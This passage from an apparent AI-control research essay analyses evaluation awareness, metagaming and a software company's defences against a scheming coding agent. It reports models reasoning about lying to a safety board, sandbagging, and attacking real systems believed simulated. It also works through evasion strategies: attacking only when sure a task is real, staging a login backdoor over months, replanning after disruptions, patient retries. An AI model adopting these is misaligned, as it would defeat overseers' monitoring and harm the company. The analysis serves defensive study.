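A model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method and results from the company's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice.

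Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 may have suspected a test in more than 43% of transcripts, because a model that noticed the test but did nothing about it would score 5 or less.

cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives little or no idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. A choice shaped by awareness could be a decision not to cheat, or it could be a decision to treat a dangerous act as part of a game. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable against misuse in hacking and biology. peralice's experiment therefore gives one hint about direction. If the awareness in Anthropic's audits worked as the added line did, the audits make Mythos 5.2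 look better behaved than it would be in real use.

### How models learn to reason about oversight

Models can learn to think about tests even when nobody intends to teach them to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked this over part of the training of OpenAI's o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They call it metagaming when a model reasons about how someone rewards, grades or oversees a task, and this isn't part of the task's scenario. In tabletop games, metagaming means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game.

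The training stage in the study used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make o3 more capable. It came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. Even so, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never said this in capability tests, although metagaming in the wider sense became more common there too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one scenario reasoning length stayed about the same while the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily.

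In another scenario, the model privately fills in a survey that will help decide what powers it gets. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which can refuse the powers if the answers look too power-seeking. In one sample, the model reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check, then worried that a hidden evaluation might compare the copy with the original. Random audits and traps are supposed to create this worry. Reasoning about hidden checks became more common during training, but the rate of misconduct in the scenario ended close to where it started.

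Incentives also affected the reasoning. In one test, the researchers told the model that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Its awareness of the test grew during training. The researchers saw no such growth when a score below the threshold would block deployment instead.

Later stages of training, which included safety training, had mixed effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In the test that rewarded underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become honest in that scenario, or it may have learned to behave well without writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya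 are still working on a way to tell which happened.

A model that behaves well mainly when it expects monitoring will be unreliable wherever it expects none. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a setting with sensitive data, where a model may conclude that nobody is likely to log its actions.

### Acting only when sure that a task is real

*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* points out that a schemer doesn't need to recognise tests if it attacks only when it is sure that a task is real. This strategy defeats testing in Chen and colleagues' model. The company therefore needs to know how often its agent can be certain that a task is real. Knowing that a detector mislabels 5% of real tasks as tests isn't enough, because the detector may be anything from slightly confident to certain that the other 95% are real.

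Replays help here because they include any signs of real use in a user's messages. But some signs can't appear in a replay before release. For example, if the coding agent finds a genuine news story about its own launch, the agent can't be in a pre-release test. The company could plant forged stories of that kind in some tests, and it could keep testing after the launch with recent tasks.

Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose making real use look more like a test. This could restrain a schemer even if it doesn't believe that any particular task is fake. It could also backfire by making other models behave in real use as they do in tests. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in tests than in real use, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while reasoning that they were simulated.

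Developers could also reduce what models know about tests. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests removing details of particular training environments, tests and oversight methods from training text. Cam is confident that this would be somewhat useful, but says the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and wants more experiments before making formal recommendations. If a defence relies on traps, it matters which facts developers remove. An agent that has never read descriptions of traps should find them harder to spot, but they won't deter it unless it knows they exist.

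## Can changing tasks and environments defeat a long plan?

Varied deployment may disrupt long plans as well as disguise tests. If the software company keeps changing the coding agent's tasks and environment, a plan that takes months may fail before the agent can finish it.

Suppose the agent wants a backdoor into the login system that no single change would reveal. In March it adds a harmless-looking helper function, in April it loosens a test, and in June it connects the two. The plan works only if the function and the loosened test survive until June, the agent keeps getting login tasks, and its notes stay where it left them. A plan like this might depend on 20 such conditions.

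The argument for variation has three premises. First, a long plan needs many conditions to hold. Second, the company can disturb those conditions at random without knowing the plan, for example by moving tasks between copies of the agent, wiping shared notes, rotating reviewers and rewriting old code. Third, the conditions fail independently, so the probability that they all survive is the product of their individual survival probabilities. If each of 20 conditions survives with probability 0.95, all of them survive 36% of the time. At 0.9, the figure falls to 12%.

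Even a small risk of failure at each step can make a long plan likely to fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has less than an even chance of getting 69 steps right. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that, if the risk of failure is constant, tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. By the same formula, a schemer's plan with a 99% chance of success has to be about 1/69 as long as one that would work half the time.

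The third premise is the weakest. With 20 conditions that each survive 95% of the time, the chance that all survive can be anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on how they are linked. If the only variation is a complete rebuild of the company's systems 5% of the time, all 20 conditions survive in the other 95% of cases. Many small, separate changes would do more to break a plan. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes the assumption that errors are independent as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It finds that agents' long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely.

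Real environments also vary on their own. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that many real systems are chaotic, so beyond some horizon even a very capable planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence would bring diminishing returns in long-term strategy. But an agent that can adjust its plan as events unfold doesn't need to predict the next six months.

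### When the agent replans

If the company deletes the helper function in May, a capable agent can write another. Suppose the agent finds a workaround for a broken condition with probability *w*. A condition that breaks 10% of the time then stops the plan with probability only 0.1(1 − *w*). The table shows the chance that a plan with 20 conditions succeeds.

| Chance of a workaround | Each condition survives 95% of the time | Each condition survives 90% of the time |
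|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 12% |
| 50% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 82% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

An agent that can work around nine in ten disruptions is barely affected by the variation. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a model in which an agent's work is either sound, contaminated by an error or beyond repair. At each step, sound work has a 3% chance of contamination, and contaminated work has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers from contamination, it has about a 10% chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, that rises to about 60%.

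Measurements suggest that agents often recover badly from mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by models from several leading developers. After a first mistake, the agent solved the task only 30.5% of the time. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

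Recovery depends heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues report that agents solved the task 72% of the time in software engineering, where tests expose mistakes and confirm repairs, and 19% of the time in general computer use, which offers less feedback. Sabotage may also offer little feedback, even in code. A test can show the agent whether its login change works, but not whether an engineer has quietly removed the hidden flaw. This is another reason to hide review records from the agent. However, these studies measured recovery from agents' own mistakes, and an agent may find it easier to deal with a file that someone else has moved.

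*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) observes that an agent has fewer ways to recover as a task goes on, because later steps depend on earlier ones. A disruption in June may therefore do more damage to a plan than one in March. The company doesn't know when a plan began, so it would have to keep making changes all year.

Better planners will also depend less on luck to complete a long plan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from early errors, while agents that explicitly looked ahead recovered no matter when the first error occurred. Varied conditions can even teach an agent to recover. In *From Failures to Supervision* (2026), researchers trained a planner for simulated physical tasks on its own failures and on deliberate disruptions. Its success rate on the longest tasks rose from 0% to 75%, although there were only four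 such tasks. A company that trains its agent to handle constant change in its ordinary work may also be teaching it to continue a sabotage plan after a disruption.

### Short plans and patient agents

Some plans need very few conditions. An agent that can copy the customer database in one command might need only access to the data and a connection to the outside. If each is available 90% of the time, independently of the other, the plan works 81% of the time. An agent that can foresee the company's changes would prefer such plans, so variation may shorten plans without making the agent less willing to attack. Removing the outside connection would protect the database far more than varying everything else.

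An agent can also build backups into a long plan. If it prepares three independent routes into the login system, each with a 12% chance of surviving, there is a 32% chance that at least one survives. If each route has a 36% chance, that rises to 74%. But the extra preparations give reviewers more to find.

Patience is a more serious difficulty. Carlsmith's example of an AI with vast aims loses little by waiting, and a plan that breaks halfway usually leaves nothing suspicious behind. The agent can drop it and start another. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that a failed attempt exposes the agent. If the agent keeps trying, it eventually succeeds before the company catches it with probability

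*s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*].

With *s* = 12% and *c* = 10%, the agent's chance of eventually succeeding is 58%. If only one failed attempt in 100 exposes the agent, the chance is 93%, and if failures never do, success is certain. Variation by itself only delays such an agent. It becomes useful when broken plans leave evidence that audits can find, or when the company replaces the model before the agent succeeds with one that doesn't share its aims.

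### New surroundings bring new openings

An opportunistic attack can work even if almost everything changes between tasks, because it needs only one good opening. The more situations an agent meets, the more likely it is to find one. If one task in 1,000 offers a chance to do serious harm, the probability of at least one such chance in 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63%. If all 5,000 of the company's daily tasks are different, the agent meets an average of five openings a day.

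The chance that an opening exists depends on the number of different situations, not the number of tasks. If the company used only 50 standard set-ups, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of containing an opening, there would be about a 5% chance that any of them did. An opening in a standard set-up would come up about 100 times a day, but engineers could inspect all 50 set-ups in advance, which they couldn't do for thousands of new ones.

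Suppose more variety lowers each condition's chance of survival from 95% to 90% and raises the number of different situations from 50 to 1,000.

| | Stable deployment | Varied deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A plan with 20 conditions succeeds | 36% | 12% |
| A plan with two conditions succeeds | 90% | 81% |
| At least one unplanned opening appears | 5% | 63% |

Variation therefore hinders premeditated attacks more than opportunistic ones, which it may make easier. That tradeoff could be worthwhile if the company also resamples suspicious actions, as long as the agent doesn't exploit the new opportunities nearly every time.

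Varying tasks and environments also gives an agent more chances to see a sign that a task is real, which helps an agent that waits for one before attacking. Simulated deployment can't reveal all the new opportunities to attack in advance, because some will have no precedent.

The company can avoid some of this by keeping the agent's permissions fixed and varying only its surroundings, such as which copy gets a task, who reviews the result, when the change goes live and how the company divides a project. It could also draw its variations from a list that engineers have already checked. A list of 200 set-ups would be short enough to inspect, though an agent that kept notes could eventually learn it.

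### Asking a question in disguise

In one area of computer science, varying the task defeats a planned attack with a provable probability. *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1990) shows how to get reliable answers from a program that is right on most inputs but may be wrong on the one that matters. The method, called random self-reduction, turns one question into several random questions of the same kind and works out the answer from the replies.

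The simplest case is a linear function, for which *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). To learn *f*(*x*), the user picks *r* at random, runs the program on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second output from the first.

Suppose a user wants *f*(20), where *f*(*x*) = 7*x* modulo 101, meaning the remainder when 7*x* is divided by 101. A saboteur has rigged the program to give a wrong answer only for 20. The user picks a random number, *r* = 57, and asks for *f*(20 + *r*) = *f*(77) and *f*(*r*) = *f*(57). The program correctly returns 34 and 96. Subtracting gives −62, which is 39 modulo 101, the same as the remainder of 7 × 20.

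The program never received the number 20. Since *r* is equally likely to be any of the 101 values, so is *x* + *r*, and neither question on its own reveals anything about *x*. The sabotage has an effect only if *r* is 0 or 20, a 2 in 101 chance. With numbers hundreds of digits long, that chance is practically zero.

Resampling would have failed here because the attack has a recurrence rate of 1. The random questions work because the program gets a different question on each attempt.

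If the program is wrong more often, the user can repeat the process and take the most common answer. The MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* use a program that is right on 7/8 of inputs. Each round runs the program on two inputs, so on average at least 3/4 of rounds give the right answer. The majority answer is wrong at most 3.4% of the time with 11 rounds and about 0.1% of the time with 31.

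The user must first know that the program is right on most inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to test this without a trusted source of answers. The first check picks two random inputs and tests whether the program's answers for them add up to its answer for their sum. The second tests whether the answer changes correctly when the input rises by 1, which rules out programs that are consistent but wrong.

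A schemer can't pass these tests and then cheat in real use, because every real question is a random input, just like the test questions. The user therefore has tests that are indistinguishable from real use, which developers of AI tests can only approximate.

The guarantee assumes that the program answers each question separately. A solver that sees both 77 and 57, and knows the method, can subtract one from the other to recover the 20. To use the method with AI agents, the company would have to send the two questions to copies that can't communicate, and make sure that neither copy keeps notes where the other can read them.

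Warmbrand lists other tasks the method covers, including multiplying integers, matrices and polynomials. To compute *x* × *y*, the user splits each number into two random parts and asks the program for four smaller products. If the program is wrong at most 1/16 of the time, all four answers are right at least 3/4 of the time.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to machine-learning models with a planted backdoor, which is a hidden way to make a model misbehave on chosen inputs. In their example, a tax authority buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is accurate in general, but its developer has planted a backdoor so that a small change in how someone writes their address turns a verdict of "fraud" into "honest". Earlier work proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in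 practice, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The defence aims to remove backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their methods need a model that is accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest number of random examples. The methods also need the correct answers to follow one of several simple patterns and the inputs to be uniformly distributed.

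The first pattern covers yes-or-no functions of many yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an odd or even number of a certain set of inputs are "yes". The method works if every parity with a nonzero weight has a large one, as in functions that depend on only a few inputs and decision trees with few levels. A backdoored model that is accurate on average must still give those parities noticeable weights, so the buyer can find them by querying the model. The buyer then discards the weights the model gave the parities and estimates new ones from trusted data. This produces an entire clean model that is practically the same whatever backdoor the developer planted.

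The other patterns are functions close to a linear function or a polynomial of real-valued inputs. Here the method cleans one answer at a time. The original trick fails because subtracting a random point from *x* can give a point outside the allowed range or in an area the attacker has corrupted. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a straight line through *x*, each uniformly random on its own. They query the model at both points and extrapolate from the answers to estimate the value at *x*, then repeat this several times and take the median. A polynomial of degree *d* needs *d* + 1 points.

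The method magnifies small errors. Under the basic guarantee, the cleaned answer for a nearly linear function of 100 inputs can be off by up to 2,000 times the model's usual error. If the model predicts prices to within $1 on most inputs, the cleaned price is within $2,000, and the attacker can still choose where in that range it falls. A refined version lowers the error and removes any consistent bias, if the random noise in the true data is harmless.

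Small variations don't give the same protection. An older defence, randomised smoothing, asks a model about many slightly altered copies of an input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy. The same problem would arise if the software company asked for its login change ten times with different file names, because the agent would recognise a login change in all ten versions. The random questions work because they can be drawn from anywhere in the range of possible inputs, far from the input that matters.

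### Why software has no such reduction

Ordinary work such as writing software has no known random self-reduction. A reduction would have to turn the company's login request into several random programming tasks, none of which reveals that anyone wants a login change. It would also need a simple, trustworthy way to build the login change from the solutions. This works with numbers because adding a random number can hide *x* and subtraction can recover the answer. Nobody knows how to add a random program to a request for a login change and later subtract it.

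The correct answers to a task's different questions must also be related. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if they are unrelated, questioning an untrusted model is essentially no better than collecting trusted examples and starting from scratch. Software has plenty of structure, but not the kind that lets someone calculate the right code for one request from the code for other, random requests.

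Even some precisely defined problems have no known reduction of this kind. According to *On Basing One-way Permutations on NP-hard Problems under Quantum Reductions* (2018), reductions exist for the hardest problems in several large classes, but nobody knows of one for the NP-complete problems. These include many scheduling and packing problems, whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find.

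Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow found a reason to doubt that a general worst-case to average-case reduction exists. Most theorists believe that there is an infinite ladder of ever harder classes of problems, and *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) explains that such a reduction would make the ladder collapse to its third level. *Average-Case Complexity* adds that Feigenbaum and Fortnow's proof covers only reductions that fix all their questions in advance, so one that chooses each question after seeing earlier replies remains possible. This doesn't prove that software can't have a reduction, but it makes a general one look unlikely.

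The company could still use random self-reduction for parts of its work, such as large matrix calculations that it gives to an untrusted system. It would have to rely on methods without this guarantee for the login change.

### Choosing at random among good answers

A company that can't randomise its questions may still be able to randomise the answers. A request for a login change has many acceptable solutions, and a scheming agent can choose the one that best serves its own aims. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes how an AI could use such choices to prepare later attacks or leave hidden messages while every answer still scores well. The paper focuses on low-stakes work, where no single answer can cause a catastrophe but a pattern across many answers could.

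Rewarding the agent for variety may not help, because it could earn the reward by renaming variables while keeping the same flaw in every version. Pfau and Irving also reject a standard technique from computer science, which accepts only solutions that pass a random test. Code offers so many free choices of spacing, comments and names that a test strict enough to remove them all would leave the agent searching for a solution practically for ever.

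One proposal is a training game between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some answers "evil". Alice, who hasn't seen the rule, answers the request. If the rule doesn't label her answer evil, she wins. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't labelled evil.

Bob can win without knowing which answers are harmful. Suppose there are eight equally good login designs and Alice always chooses the third. Bob can label only that one evil, offer another design and win every time. If Alice chooses evenly among the eight, a rule that labels one design evil wins only one time in eight. Pfau and Irving argue that with unlimited computing power, Alice's only stable strategy is to choose evenly among all high-scoring answers, so she can't use her choice to pursue a hidden aim.

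Choosing evenly among high-scoring answers isn't necessarily safe, because some of them may be harmful. They therefore assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score. This would be true if each flaw were a small defect that someone could remove without changing the rest of the answer. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's answers are good.

That guarantee is far too weak against a single decisive flaw, but it could do much more against a long plan. Suppose a plan needs a particular kind of choice in each of 20 changes, and half of the acceptable answers to each would serve. If the answers are chosen independently at random, all 20 would suit the plan about once in a million attempts. The probabilities multiply because the choices are independent, whereas conditions in the company's systems may be linked. An agent that replans could still exploit whichever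 flaws the random choices left.

A critic objected that the proposal could make an honest AI worse. If Alice always gave good answers, Bob could use a rule that labels good answers evil, and training would push her towards giving bad ones up to half the time. The reply was that harmful answers should be a tiny share of all good-scoring ones, so an AI that is always helpful is already close to choosing evenly among them. If five in 1,000 good-scoring answers are harmful, for example, choosing evenly produces a harmful one 0.5% of the time. According to the same reply, keeping the total chance of harm low enough for high-stakes work would still require a very strong assumption, which probably fails for flaws hidden in code.

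The critic preferred to train the AI to stay close to what a careful human would write, because unusual choices are the most likely to hide something. That would require a steady supply of human work, and it could hold back an AI that is better than the humans it imitates.

Pfau and Irving don't know how well the game works when both players have limited computing power. To make it manageable, they suggest restricting Bob to rules that a short written prompt can express. These rules would ignore trivial differences like variable names. Bob and Alice could also collude if they shared hidden aims.

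A serious test of the proposal would be to train a model to write code with vulnerabilities, then train it on the game and see whether the vulnerabilities fell back to their usual rate.

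## How much usefulness do these measures cost?

The software company's costs are easiest to work out per action, such as opening a file or running a test. Suppose the coding agent is not scheming and takes 20 actions on each of its 5,000 daily tasks, or 100,000 actions a day.

If the automatic check has a false alarm rate of 2%, it flags 2,000 actions a day. Redrawing each of these once adds 2% to the company's sampling. Drawing every action three times adds 200,000 samples a day, or 200%. Auditing 0.5% of actions at six minutes each takes 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for about eight people.

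Audit time rises in proportion to *a*, at ten hours a day for every 0.1% of actions audited. Auditing 2% of actions would take 200 hours a day, and the 20% needed for deterrence in the earlier example would take 2,000. The overhead of triple drawing does not depend on *a* or *f*.

Redrawing reduces usefulness more as *f* rises, and the loss grows much faster if the company restarts the whole task instead of redrawing only the flagged action. The table assumes that false alarms are independent and that a restarted task has to finish without a false alarm.

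| False alarm rate *f* | Extra sampling if the company redraws each flagged action once | Tasks with at least one false alarm | Extra sampling if the company restarts the task at every false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 33% | 24% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 79% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | 261% |

If some tasks trigger a false alarm on every attempt, restarting them never works, and somebody has to step in.

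### The price of an extra sample

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 350,000 steps by coding agents that 43 developers used between September 2025 and June 2026. A step is one call to the model plus any commands that result from it. The average step cost $0.11 at list prices, so 100,000 steps a day would cost $11,000. At that price, redrawing 2,000 flagged actions would add $220 a day, and redrawing every step twice would add $22,000.

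The price of a redraw depends on timing. An agent rereads the whole history of its task at every step. Providers temporarily keep a processed copy of that text, called a cache, and charge about a tenth of the normal price for reading from it. Even at that price, rereading made up 59.5% of the cost in the data Zhu and colleagues collected, compared with 29.2% for new input and 11.2% for the model's output.

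An immediate redraw reads nearly all of its input from the cache and costs about $0.08, so two extra draws of every action would cost about $16,000 a day. If the company could generate all three draws from a single reading of the history, it would pay only for the extra output, about $2,500 a day. But if someone spends an hour looking at a flagged action first, the cache may expire, and the redraw then costs about $0.70. At that price, redrawing 2,000 flagged actions a day costs $1,400 instead of $160.

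The cost of restarting a whole task is hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times each. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The more expensive runs weren't reliably more accurate, and in them the models often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

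### Delay

In the data from Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex took about 3.1 seconds to start producing text at each step. A typical output of 214 tokens would take another 3.5 seconds, so one redraw adds between six and seven seconds. Redrawing each action in a 20-action task twice, one redraw after another, would add more than four minutes. The average whole request in that data took 4.3 minutes.

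Drawing the samples at the same time avoids most of this wait, but the company then pays for all of them, even when the first would have been enough. In *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026), methods that stop sampling once they have enough evidence used fewer samples than a method that drew everything at once, but needed more rounds. Judging several drafts can be quick if they share a context. In the robot-control experiments of *TokenPB* (2026), scoring more candidate actions added almost no time, although 64 candidates needed about 32 GB of memory, compared with 20 GB for 16.

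Waiting for a person delays tasks far longer than waiting for a model. If someone has to approve every flagged action, and each approval takes half an hour to arrive, a third of the company's tasks are delayed by at least half an hour. At six minutes per flag, staff would also spend 200 hours a day on approvals, four times as long as on the audits.

### When the new draft is worse

Resampling an honest agent should produce an output about as good as the original on average, unless the check tends to flag unusual but good solutions. The replacements will then be more conventional and sometimes worse.

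A new draft can also fail to fit the steps before it. Suppose the agent renames a function and plans to update the code that uses it in the next step. The check flags that next step, and the new draft does something else first. The agent may notice later that the old name no longer works, or it may leave the program broken. If new drafts are right 90% of the time and the originals were right 95% of the time, 2,000 false alarms a day lead to 100 extra faulty actions. These could cost the company more than the $160 it spends on the samples.

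Some experiments have used extra draws to improve results, with limited success. *PlanDiv* (2026) tested a robot-control model from many starting positions. One draw succeeded in 76% of them, and at least one of eight draws succeeded in 86%, so even a perfect method of choosing among the eight would have fixed only about 42% of the single-draw failures. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) found that drawing more candidates made phone-app agents more accurate, but sometimes replaced a wrong action with a different kind of mistake.

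The 5% loss of usefulness in the *Ctrl-Z* experiment may therefore not apply to other agents and tasks. The company would have to measure how many tasks its own agent completes with and without redraws.

### Faults that staff can't reproduce

When a customer reports that the agent broke the login page, an engineer will want to repeat the run and watch what happens, but the agent may do something different the second time.

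Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The answers differed because servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and an engineer can't recreate that load afterwards.

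The lab rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 short requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built the fix into their software for running models. The engineer may also need the original hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can change a model's answers, especially if the model reasons at length.

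Without such a fix, rare faults are expensive to reproduce. If a fault appears in eight runs out of 1,000, an engineer needs about 370 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. At 20 actions per run and $0.11 per action, that costs about $800.

Resampling makes faults harder to trace, because the action that caused the fault may have been a second draft. The company should store both drafts and everything the agent had read, so that an engineer can see what happened without repeating the run. It can also keep using random draws but make them repeatable, by making the calculations deterministic and recording the random number generator's starting state. It has to hide that state from the agent until the work is finished.

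### What variation disrupts

Varied deployment can make the prompt cache useless, because the cache can reuse only the opening text that exactly matches an earlier request. Everything after the first change is processed as new.

In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) compared research agents from three providers with and without caching. They disabled caching by putting a unique code at the start of the instructions. Caching cut costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%. An agent that lost the cache would therefore cost between 1.7 and 4.9 times as much.

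Developers often lose the benefit of caching by accident. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 caching faults in ten popular agent systems and found that 108 produced no error message. One system reassembled the agent's instructions at every turn, which raised costs by roughly 75%. Another put the exact time at the start of the instructions, which broke the cache until its developer replaced the time with the date.

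The software company can avoid most of this cost by choosing each task's variations at the start, keeping them fixed until the task ends, and putting them after any instructions that all tasks share. If it changed the opening text before every action, it would pay full price for the agent to reread its whole history each time. At the prices and history lengths in the data from Zhu and colleagues, that would add about $59,000 to a daily bill of $11,000. Moving every task once to a copy with no cache would add about $3,000.

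Rewording a task can also remove information the agent needs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that cutting a full specification down to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%.

Shuffling tasks between copies of the agent may waste what one copy has learned about a project, such as which tests fail for harmless reasons. It isn't clear how valuable that knowledge is. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared plain web agents with agents that stored skills or memories from earlier tasks. In its test with a higher step limit, which allowed the plain agent 20 steps and the others 15, the plain agent succeeded 48.6% of the time and used 106,200 tokens per task. The best of the others succeeded 47.4% of the time and used 145,600. Wiping an agent's notes may therefore barely reduce its usefulness on short web tasks, though a project that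 lasts for weeks could be different.

### How much can people review?

A company can do fifty hours of audits a day only if it can find enough reviewers and they stay attentive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set a target of doubling its output with AI. The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

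The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half of all changes. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many others without comment. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval.

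He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, since the company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. But the reversal rate only reflects faults that somebody noticed, and a saboteur would try to plant faults that go unnoticed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend in open-source AI projects, where human review became less common as signs of automation increased. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

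AI reviewers can take over some of the work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up.

Overloading the reviewers who carry out random audits lowers *d*. If the software company doubled the audit rate without hiring anyone, its reviewers would have three minutes per action instead of six. If that halved the share of harmful actions they recognised, *ad* would stay the same, so the extra audits would achieve nothing. The company can check for this by planting known flaws among the audited actions and counting how many the reviewers find.

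### Quantilization

Some of these trade-offs have a formal counterpart in quantilization, a method Jessica Taylor proposed for choosing actions when the measure of usefulness may be wrong. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises it. The method starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the login changes that careful engineers would write. It ranks them by estimated usefulness and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. At *q* = 1 it imitates the engineers, and as *q* approaches 0 it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring change.

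Choosing from the best tenth of actions can make any given action at most ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, even if all the harmful actions are in that tenth. In general, choosing from the best fraction *q* limits expected harm to 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the engineers' changes contains a serious flaw, and their changes have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100.

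| Fraction *q* | Average score of the chosen change | Highest possible chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 99.995 | 100% |

Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.1 gains 45 points and multiplies the limit on risk by ten. Lowering it again to 0.01 gains only 4.5 more points and multiplies the limit by another factor of ten.

The bound guarantees nothing when *q* is no larger than the trusted distribution's chance of harm, as in the last row, because it then allows harm every time. A company can't avoid this problem by using the suspect agent as its trusted distribution. If the agent attacks 10% of the time, every change chosen at *q* = 0.1 could be an attack.

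The bound also weakens over repeated choices, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan needs three particular changes, and the engineers would make each one 10% of the time. They would complete the plan by chance once in 1,000 attempts, but the method could complete it every time with *q* = 0.1 at each step.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the score can underestimate an action. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Carey also tested the method on three simple games and simulations with misleading scores. In all three, quantilizers did better than agents trained only to maximise the score, but they clearly beat imitation in only one.

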